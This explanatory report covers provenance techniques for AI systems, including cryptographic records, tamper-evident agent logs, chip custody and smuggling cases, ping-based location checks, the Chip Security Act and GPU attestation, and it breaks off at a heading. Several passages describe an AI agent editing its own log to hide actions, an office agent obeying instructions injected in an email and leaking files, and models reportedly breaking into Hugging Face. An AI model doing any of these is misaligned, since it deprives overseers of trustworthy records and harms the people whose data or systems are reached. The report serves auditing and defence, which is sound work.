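# Provenance techniques for AI systems: tracing the hardware, model, computation and agent behind an action

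## What provenance records are and what they can prove

A provenance record is evidence of where a chip, a model, a computation or an action came from and who was responsible for it. Most of these records are digital, such as a chip's serial number, a fingerprint of a model's files, a data centre's entry for one training run, or a signed credential that a program presents before it spends someone's money. When an AI system has caused harm or broken a rule, investigators use these records to trace what happened back to the machines and people behind it.

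Several organisations usually hold part of that trail. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, so it can send mail, change files or start further agents. Its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it, often rents the model from a model vendor, which hosts the model and logs the calls to it. The vendor may in turn rent its chips. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on any suitable machine. An investigator therefore has five questions, and a different kind of record helps answer each.

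| Question | Record | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Which hardware ran it? | Serial number; custody record (who held the chip, where and when); attestation (a device's signed statement about its identity and software) | Chip maker, data-centre owner |
| Which model was it? | Hash of the weights; signed record of the earlier models behind it | Developer, model vendor |
| Which computation produced it? | Job record: owner, time, chips and inputs of one computation | Data-centre owner |
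| Who authorised it? | Agent token: a signed credential naming the agent, its principal and its limits | Operator |
| What did it do? | Tamper-evident log of actions | Operator, model vendor, the services it touched |

No row can replace another. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the identity of a model from that of a configured agent, because two deployments of the same weights have the same weight hash even when different instructions make them behave quite differently. The authority row is often empty. The paper cites figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If five agents log in with the same key, it cannot show which of them placed the order.

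An accurate authority record can also point to the wrong person. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and an office agent follows them and sends out confidential files. The agent's token names the employee it works for, so only a log that includes the text the agent read would lead to the attacker. For this reason, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Existing incident databases rely mostly on public information, which seldom includes an agent's reasoning or browsing history.

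### The building blocks

Nearly all of these records rest on a few cryptographic tools. The simplest is the hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of data that changes unpredictably if any bit of the data changes. The common function SHA-256 turns any input, whether one sentence or a terabyte of weights, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and brute force would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. So an investigator who obtained a file's hash in March can check whether the file a company hands over in June is the same one. The check can't show that two files are nearly the same, because changing even one weight out of a trillion produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original.

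A digital signature links a record to a key, and possibly to the person who holds it. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software hashes the record and computes a signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the record. The check fails if the record has changed or if a different key made the signature.

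The checker still needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement, usually from a third party, that a public key belongs to a named holder. That third party may have its own certificate from someone else, and so on up to a root key that the checker has decided to trust. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) describes such a hierarchy for AI. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, and it expired in October 2026. In this design, a provider's root key lasts for years, the keys that sign model records last for months, and the keys that sign individual outputs last for days or weeks. A thief who steals one of the short-lived keys can forge the outputs of one deployment, while one who steals the root key can forge the whole chain. The provider runs its own root, so an outsider who distrusts the provider gains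 little from the hierarchy alone.

Companies often want to commit to a fact now but keep it secret until someone has a right to see it. A plain hash can expose the fact if outsiders can guess it. For example, if a record names one of fifty customers, a rival can hash all fifty names and see which one matches. A salted commitment prevents this by adding a long secret random number, the salt, before hashing. The company later reveals the record and the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. The company cannot substitute a different record, but it can refuse to reveal anything.

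A company's own clock is weak evidence in its favour, so an outside party needs to confirm the date of a record. Under RFC 3161, the internet standard for trusted timestamps, the company sends a hash of the record to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. The authority never sees the record itself. The signed timestamp proves that the record existed by that time. It doesn't show how much earlier the record was written, or whether the company also had a contradictory version timestamped.

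The last tool, the Merkle tree, lets someone sign many records at once and later show only one of them. For eight job records, software first hashes each record to get H1 to H8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this process until a single hash, the root, remains.

```
                      root
               /               \
          H1234                 H5678
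         /     \               /     \
      H12       H34         H56       H78
     /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4     H5   H6   H7   H8
```

Say the company signed and timestamped the root in March. In June an investigator wants proof that record 3 was among the eight, and the company would rather not show the other seven. It hands over record 3 and three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The investigator then

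1. hashes record 3 to get H3;
2. joins H3 with H4 and hashes them to get H34;
3. joins H12 with H34 and hashes them to get H1234;
4. joins H1234 with H5678 and hashes them, and compares the result with the signed root.

A match proves that record 3 was in the tree, because a false record could match only through a hash collision somewhere along the path. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. The sample record in Sharif's draft covers 15 million training documents, and a proof for any one of them takes at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. The proof can leak information, because H4 is the hash of a record that the investigator has no right to see. If that record is short and predictable, the investigator could guess its contents and check the guess against H4, so a careful company salts every record before building the tree.

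### Integrity, authenticity, completeness and truth

People who call a record "verified" may mean any of four things. Integrity means nobody has changed the record since it was hashed or signed. Authenticity means the holder of a particular key signed it. Completeness means nothing relevant is missing, and truth means what the record states is correct. A valid signature establishes integrity and authenticity, but not completeness or truth.

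Sharif's sample record shows the gap. It contains a Merkle root for the training documents, their number, a field reading "all_licensed": true, and a signature. Suppose the developer also trained on 200,000 pirated books and left them out of the tree. The 15 million documents in the tree would still produce a valid root, and the signature would still verify. A person or program simply filled in the licensing field, and the signature verifies whether or not the field is true. But the developer can no longer easily deny having made the claim, so if an investigator finds the books by another route, the record shows that the developer signed a false statement.

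Signed log entries cannot prove that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this with two possible worlds. In one, the agent never broke the rule. In the other, it did, and the company left the action out of the log. The company submits the same signed entries in both, so checking them cannot tell the two worlds apart. The paper also reports a small experiment on a hash chain, a log in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the links. Researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications. The chain that the agent's own software kept about itself flagged none of them, as the proof predicts, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

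Designs differ in how they handle missing events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly does not aim for completeness. The recorder protects the events that reach it, and some may not. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders at the points an agent has to pass in order to act, such as calls to the model, calls to tools and messages to other agents. Each recorder numbers its entries in sequence and regularly publishes a root to a transparency log, a public list that accepts additions only. If entry 412 is missing, there is a visible gap between 411 and 413. An action through a channel without a recorder never gets a number, so it leaves no gap.

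Gaps also arise without dishonesty. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites published designs that write their logs in the background, or let an action proceed when logging fails. These systems are most likely to lose entries under stress, when investigators are most likely to need them. A system may also make the opposite error and log permission for an action that never runs.

Checking whether a record is true requires evidence from outside the record. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) tested a scheme with deliberately dishonest recorders, which committed fabricated results along with correct hashes of those fabrications. Comparing hashes caught nothing because the hashes matched the fabricated results. The challenger had to re-run the step and compare the new result with the claimed one. The more sophisticated cheats prepared for that by re-running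 the step themselves and submitting whichever fabrication came closest to the result they got.

Most agent systems do not yet protect their records well enough for these problems to arise. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of records on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

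### When the mathematics weakens

Even integrity and authenticity hold only under certain conditions. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a design for verifying agents' actions, lists three: nobody can forge signatures, nobody can find hash collisions, and nobody has stolen the signing key. Until recently, most engineers worried only about stolen keys.

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms that should withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US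 standards institute NIST. Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not name the affected systems.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that signatures on 256-bit elliptic curves, including the very common P-256 and Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He infers this mainly from the advisory's list of algorithms to look for, which includes those curves but omits the larger P-384 curve and RSA, an older signature method. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the list might look the same without a new attack. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) leans towards Valsorda's view.

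All three wrote before the companies' joint statement. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, had connected the advisory with Anthropic's papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, but the companies say the weaknesses have nothing to do with those papers. Their statement removes that rival explanation and makes an attack on the older curves more likely, though nobody with access to the findings has confirmed one.

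The answer directly affects provenance schemes. Sharif's draft, for example, signs every link of its chain with P-256. If forgery became practical, an attacker could fabricate a record in a company's name, and a guilty company could claim that a genuine record was forged. Issuing new keys would not be enough because, as Hurst explains, anyone who still trusts the old root remains exposed, even if they also trust its replacement. Valsorda recommends moving to ML-DSA, a NIST post-quantum signature standard, with RSA or P-384 as a stopgap.

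Hash functions are less vulnerable than signature schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an AI-found attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a candidate signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review. It reported much weaker results against hash functions, including a gain of less than tenfold on SHA-1, an older function that SHA-256 has largely replaced. A Merkle root that several independent parties recorded in 2025 should therefore remain good evidence even if the signature on it becomes forgeable. Holders of old signed records can protect them by obtaining new timestamps under ML-DSA while the old signatures are still hard to forge.

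### Who might be cheating

The protection a record needs depends on who might want it to be wrong. The mildest case is a careless operator who forges nothing but shares keys between agents, deletes logs after a month or fails to notice that the recorder crashed. Separate keys, longer retention and an ordinary signed log solve most of the problem.

A dishonest company can make that same signed log misleading, because it holds the signing key and decides what the log records. *VET Your Agent* (2025) assumes a fully malicious host that may swap one model for another, invent or suppress outputs, or show only the flattering ones. With such a host, evidence has to come from a source it does not control.

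Many companies and governments would not be that extreme. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) considers a "covert adversary", who cheats only where detection is unlikely. Spot checks can work against such an adversary. Suppose a company declares 10,000 computations and falsifies 100 of them. If a verifier re-runs 200 at random, the chance of catching at least one falsified computation is about 87%. If the company falsifies only one, the chance drops to 2%. The verifier samples only declared computations, so this check cannot catch any that the company never declared.

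A hostile state may own the building, the chips and the electricity meter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between the attestation that cloud companies sell today and attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the machines. Measurements from outside the chip offer limited help. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a power reading cannot rule out. On NVIDIA A100 chips the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, which is no limit at all, and a cheating schedule constructed for the paper hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. With the same meter, the figure fell to 0.059 if the inspected party agreed to the tightest set of added restrictions, including the verifier's right to re-run the declared work under observed conditions.

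An AI agent with access to the records is a newer kind of adversary, and it can falsify them even when its operator is honest. Agents do enter systems that nobody meant them to reach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. An agent that can write to its own log can alter it to hide what it did. *HANSARD* therefore uses recorders that are not agents, so that the text they record cannot steer them, and keeps their signing keys in isolated hardware. *Proof of Execution* allows for an attacker who takes over the agent's planning or calls tools outside the approved route, but its guarantee still depends on keeping the gateway's signing key secure, because an agent that obtained the key could write a false history with valid signatures.

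## Chip serial numbers, custody records and location checks

To identify the hardware that ran an AI system, an investigator has to tell one chip from thousands of the same model, then find out who held it and where. The chips that matter most are accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic inside AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful GPUs to China, which gives smugglers a strong reason to falsify chip records. Court cases against smugglers are the best evidence of how those records fail.

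### Telling one chip from another

An accelerator can carry up to four identifiers, which differ mainly in how hard they are to fake.

| Identifier | How an inspector reads it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Printed label on the board, server or box | By eye or with a barcode scanner | Anyone can peel it off, copy it or stick it on another machine |
| Electronic serial number, stored in memory on the board | With a software command on a running machine | Altered software can report any number; a repairer can rewrite or replace the memory |
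| Secret key, fused into the chip at manufacture | The chip signs a fresh random number | A skilled attacker may extract the key; the key is lost if the chip dies |
| Physical fingerprint of the silicon | By measuring small manufacturing variations | Heat and age blur it; without a factory measurement there is nothing to compare |

Nvidia's standard management software reports a serial number that should match the one printed on the board, so an inspector who compares the two will catch a careless sticker swap. But whoever controls the machine can make the software report a different number. The server's chassis has its own serial number, but checking it doesn't show whether the original eight GPUs are still inside.

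A fused key is much harder to fake. At the factory, the maker burns a secret number into microscopic fuses on the chip and records the matching public key. An inspector can later send the chip a random number to sign. Replaying an old answer won't work, because the number is different each time. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that, according to Nvidia's documentation, its processors already contain a suitable key. A valid signature shows that the chip holding the key answered, but not which building it is in or who owns it.

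Physical fingerprints work because no two pieces of silicon are quite alike. When certain memory cells receive power, for example, each tends to settle at 0 or 1, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. The pattern is noisy, so the inspector looks for a close match. Out of 1,000 cells, the same chip might disagree with its factory measurement on 50, while a different chip might disagree on about 500. A fingerprint could identify a chip whose label and electronic serial are both false, but only if someone measured the chip at the factory. An inspector who takes the reading remotely also has to trust the software that reports it.

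### From the factory to the scrapyard

Even a perfect identifier is of little use without a custody record. For example, a contract manufacturer makes the silicon for an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, and other firms may package and test it. The custody record is best at this stage, because few companies have handled the chip and Nvidia needs a list of serial numbers and first buyers for its own purposes, such as warranty claims.

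An assembler then mounts eight of the chips on a baseboard. A server maker such as Supermicro or Lenovo buys the board, perhaps through a distributor, and builds it into a server. The record stays complete through these steps only if every company writes down which serial numbers it received and which it passed on. An invoice that lists only "300 baseboards" leaves a gap because it doesn't identify which ones were sold.

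The Wire China describes court documents about an order of exactly that size. On 15 January 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global, a Houston company. Two days later Hao Global's owner, Alan Hao Hsu, paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. It covered 300 baseboards with 800 H100s and 1,600 of the newer H200s, or about $23,000 a chip. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 baseboards for collection. A complete list of the 256 chips in that first batch would have shown only Hao Global as the buyer, so the bank transfer was a better clue to who was paying.

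Suppose our H100 does reach a data centre with an honest owner, whose inventory ties the chip's serial number to a rack. When a technician sends a faulty board back to the maker and installs a replacement, the inventory will list the old chip and omit the new one until somebody updates it. A few years later, the owner may sell the machines in bulk to a broker who cares about their model and condition but not their serial numbers. A recycler may certify that it destroyed a tonne of circuit boards without listing their serial numbers, so a dishonest owner can easily report a working chip as scrap and then sell it.

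Smugglers usually break the custody record earlier, at a company set up for this purpose. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country typically imports the chips legally. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. An investigator who follows the paperwork finds the name of a company with no office or staff left to question. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. C4ADS (2026), a research group that maps illicit networks, found that university purchases are also an active smuggling route.

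American authorities have tried to track shipments past that point. *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (SiliconANGLE, August 2025) relayed a Reuters report that they had hidden tracking devices in servers at high risk of diversion. A tracker can record the missing part of a route without help from the people who held the goods, but it can't track chips that someone has removed from the server.

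### How smugglers falsified the records

False paperwork is easy to produce, and it worked for months in Hsu's case. He and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025, according to *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a U.S. Department of Justice press release on an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, misdescribing both the goods and the recipients on the shipping papers. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

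The same press release describes an alleged label fraud. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, of working with people who bought GPUs through straw purchasers, buyers who hide the real customer. Gong's workers allegedly removed the Nvidia labels in American warehouses, replaced them with labels for a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the GPUs for export as generic computer parts. A new label can fool a customs officer who looks at the outside of the goods. It doesn't change the electronic serial or the fused key, but reading those requires powering up the chip, which is seldom practical at a port.

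Serial numbers mattered more in a case against three people linked to Supermicro, whom prosecutors charged in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, of its Taiwan office, directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and false documents named it as the end user. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

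The manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the servers, so the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the real ones should have been. The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025. When the US Department of Commerce planned its own inspection, a broker named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun and an associate allegedly prepared some of the same replicas again. Surveillance cameras filmed them using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

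Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The charges against the others remain unproven. On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed an updated indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he used his companies as a front for orders for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Liaw is awaiting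 trial, while Chang and Shao are at large.

Comparing the stickers in that warehouse with the sales records would have been a weak test, because the same people controlled both. A better test would have been to pick servers at random, switch them on and have their chips sign a random number. A replica that doesn't work would fail immediately. If the smugglers had kept one real server for every nineteen dummies, one random pick would have passed 5% of the time, but two picks would both have passed only about 0.25% of the time. The inspector would have to choose the servers, because the warehouse staff could otherwise present only real ones.

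### Registries, and the chips that came before them

Several proposals would replace the scattered custody records with a central registry of each chip's serial number or public key, owner and permitted location, updated at every sale. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining such a registry with technical location checks. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That role could go to the chip designers, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Without such a body, each holder reports its own transfers, and holders who smuggle chips are the least likely to do so.

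Other proposals would register clusters, groups of chips that work together, instead of single chips. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examines a proposed treaty that would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. He simulates a training run split across sites just small enough to stay off the registry, connected by ordinary 100-megabit internet. He estimates that $1.6 million of hardware could exceed the treaty's training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, $31 million could reach 10<sup>25</sup>, the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, and $3.8 billion could reach 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in California's law. The figures extrapolate from smaller experiments, but they show why a cluster registry also needs a chip registry. The $31 million configuration uses 34 sites with 16 chips each, so no site would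 appear in the cluster registry. A chip registry could show one buyer accumulating all 544 chips, unless the buyer bought them through several front companies.

Old chips are harder to trace. One of Rahman's configurations, with a training budget equal to that of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, uses 31,250 A100s, the generation before the H100. He often finds the A100 the best choice for an evader because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory. A registry that opened in 2027 and listed only new sales would miss every A100 already in use. Smugglers could also claim that any unregistered chip predates the registry.

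The maker's production records can disprove that excuse for newer chips, since any chip built after the registry opened should have an entry. The registry could add older chips when their owners need something from the maker, such as a repair or a software licence. Honest owners would gradually register their chips this way, but the chips still missing would include many that owners had scrapped or forgotten, as well as smuggled ones. The fused key helps less with older chips, because Nvidia began to offer customers remote attestation with the H100 generation.

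### Finding a chip by timing its replies

A registry says where a chip should be. To check where it is, most proposals rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Satellite navigation is a poor alternative, since GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and an attacker can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Ping-based location works like this:

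1. A landmark, a server at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its fused key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.
4. It multiplies the round-trip time by the speed of the signal and halves the result, since the signal had to travel both ways.
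5. It repeats the test and keeps the shortest time, because network congestion can only add delay.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds,

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is in nearby Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen and the rest of China. It doesn't distinguish Johor from Kuala Lumpur, but that hardly matters for export controls. Each landmark's reply time places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so with several landmarks, the chip must lie where the circles overlap. Near a border, the time limit has to be much shorter. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply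 within 1.4 milliseconds.

Cheating is difficult because added delay only makes a chip look farther away. A smuggler in Shenzhen could put a relay computer in Johor to receive the ping, but the relay lacks the chip's key, so it has to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The reply then arrives too late to have come from a chip in Johor. To pass the check, the smuggler would have to extract the key and load it into a device near the landmark.

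Poor design can make a location check easier to cheat. Signing takes time, and every millisecond adds 100 km to the estimate. If a chip needs 20 milliseconds to sign, it can appear to be 2,000 km away even when it is in the same building as the landmark. Timing a quick unsigned reply and checking the signature separately avoids this error, but it lets a device closer to the landmark send the quick reply while the real chip signs in Shenzhen. Radio signals in air and laser signals in space also travel at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a cheat with a microwave or satellite link could answer from up to 1,500 km away within the same 10 milliseconds. A cautious verifier would use this higher speed in the formula and accept the larger circle.

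Transformer and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* both report that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. The demonstration used ordinary servers from Google's cloud as landmarks. Transformer gives no figure for its accuracy, so the demonstration is evidence that the chips can take part in such an exchange, but not that the exchange can locate them to within a given distance. IAPS expects the method to be much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls.

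Checking chips' locations should also be cheap. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. A denser network would cost more. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is about 2.5% of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025.

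The larger weakness is that pings get no response from chips in data centres without an internet connection, or from smuggled chips whose new owners have blocked the pings. CSET therefore recommends pairing pings with physical inspections to follow up leads. It rates this combination above GPS-like methods, inventory software and inspections by video or mail, but warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. In the Supermicro case, pings could have given the manufacturer an early lead, because thousands of servers in one customer's warehouses would have stopped responding or responded too slowly.

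Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive alternative, in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm that they can still reach one another. The check doesn't reveal where the machines are, but a thief would have to move them all together to avoid notice. It would catch someone who sold off a few servers, but might miss a smuggler who shipped the whole order, as prosecutors say happened with the $2.5 billion of servers.

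A location check can't identify who is using a chip. A GPU in Singapore may work all day for a customer in another country, and its replies to a landmark would look the same as if the customer were local. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly argues that a chip's location means little without context. It also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because chips sit deep inside servers and layers of other infrastructure. That argument is weaker against pings, which need only an occasional reply from the chip.

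### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn some of these ideas into American law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. As drafted, it would let the Commerce Department choose among facility inspections, company attestations (a company's own statements about where its chips are) and ping-based signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. These options differ greatly in strength, and attestations are weak because a smuggler who forges end-user certificates would also sign a false attestation.

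The bill's wording on inspections also has a gap. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lists "periodic" on-site audits among the acceptable mechanisms. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that people can prepare for inspections unless they are random or at very short notice, and the hair dryer incident supports this objection.

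Rehman notes that the same version allows but does not require Commerce to record where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. It also requires a security mechanism for chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. An accelerator that has been in the same Malaysian data centre since 2024 would therefore seem not to need one until its owner moves or sells it, so the act would leave much of the problem of older chips unsolved.

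Industry groups have opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, a technology lobby, called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility review first. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia also worries about customers' trust. When Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, the company said they contain no kill switches or backdoors. If foreign customers come to see American chips as surveillance devices, they may buy from Huawei instead.

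Supporters answer that the bill requires no such thing. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* goes further and says that the bill prohibits kill switches. But the clause it quotes only rules out reading the act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which ties a chip's operation to its location. A company could still add either one, or a later law could require it. The trust objection therefore has some substance, although timing a signed reply needs neither and doesn't expose the data on the chip.

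The claim that tracking is infeasible looks weaker. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could track its chips. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, so Foster is the only source for this account. The H100 demonstration also suggests that tracking is feasible.

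In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a product that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it could also indicate which country the chips are in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling. It would help an honest company notice missing machines, but a smuggler could choose not to use it.

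On 9 December 2026, The Business Times reported that the House's final version of the annual defence authorisation bill included the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills, and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. If the final text keeps the committee's deadlines, Commerce will have a year from enactment to require a first mechanism, twice as long as the original bill allowed. In that case, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027. Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year, which would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect.

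## Hardware attestation: what a machine can prove about itself

Attestation is a machine's signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. A signed reply to a ping can show roughly where a chip is, but not what software is running on it. Chip makers sell attestation mainly to cloud customers who don't want to trust the company that runs their rented servers. An investigator can use it to check a company's claim about what a particular machine was running.

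The usual vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force and not formally a standard. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, and the verifier checks that evidence. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for example by sending a secret model to the server or, in an investigation, by believing the owner's account. The manufacturer usually vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly, and publishes the hashes of approved software.

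One company can fill several of these roles. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, Nvidia runs the service that verifies reports from its GPUs, the service that supplies the approved values and the one that checks for revoked certificates. A relying party who uses all three is trusting Nvidia to vouch for its own chips.

### One attestation from start to finish

Nvidia has published only outlines of how its GPUs perform attestation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100 by observing the driver as it ran and comparing their observations with Nvidia's patents.

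Hardware attestation begins in the factory, with an identity key fused into the chip. Nvidia signs a certificate for this key, and only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. The key and the unchangeable code that runs first at start-up form the root of trust, which a verifier has to trust without evidence because nothing beneath it can measure it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the factory also needs protection. If the maker generates keys outside the chip and copies them in, an attacker at the factory could copy them too. If the chip generates its own key, the attacker instead has to get the maker to certify a false one.

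When the GPU starts, the unchangeable code checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware, records its hash and then runs it. That piece does the same for the one after it. Checking the signatures is called secure boot, and it stops unsigned firmware from running. Recording the hashes is called measured boot, and it identifies which version ran, since an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

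Many servers combine these hashes in a register that software can add to but not overwrite:

new value = hash(old value joined to the hash of the next component)

Suppose the register starts at zero and the server loads a bootloader and then an operating system. The final value depends on both components and their order. A modified bootloader can't remove its own hash, because earlier code added that hash before the bootloader ran. An attacker would have to break the hash function to get back to the approved value. Nvidia's GPU instead keeps its measurements as separate records, so a verifier can see which one is wrong.

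The GPU also mixes its fused secret with some of the firmware measurements to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. Different firmware therefore produces a different key, which stops a chip with old firmware from signing as if it had the new version. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the chip is ready to answer a challenge:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number.
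2. The GPU returns a report with that number, its driver and firmware versions and 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting. It signs the report with the attestation key.
3. The verifier follows the signature through a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a compromised driver could supply a false one.
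4. It asks Nvidia's server whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
5. It downloads Nvidia's signed lists of approved hashes for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means failure.

The random number proves that the GPU signed the report after the challenge, but not that the machine stayed in the same state afterwards. An investigator who arrives in June can't challenge the machine as it was in March, so they need reports that someone collected in March. If the owner chose the random numbers, it could have produced the "March" reports in June.

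Two dates from outside the machine would close that gap. RFC 9334 describes a central distributor that periodically sends out values to use in place of individual random numbers. If a value is unpredictable, the GPU can't have signed a report containing it before the value was released. A trusted timestamp added to the report soon after the release would then prove that the report existed by that time.

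### What the report contains

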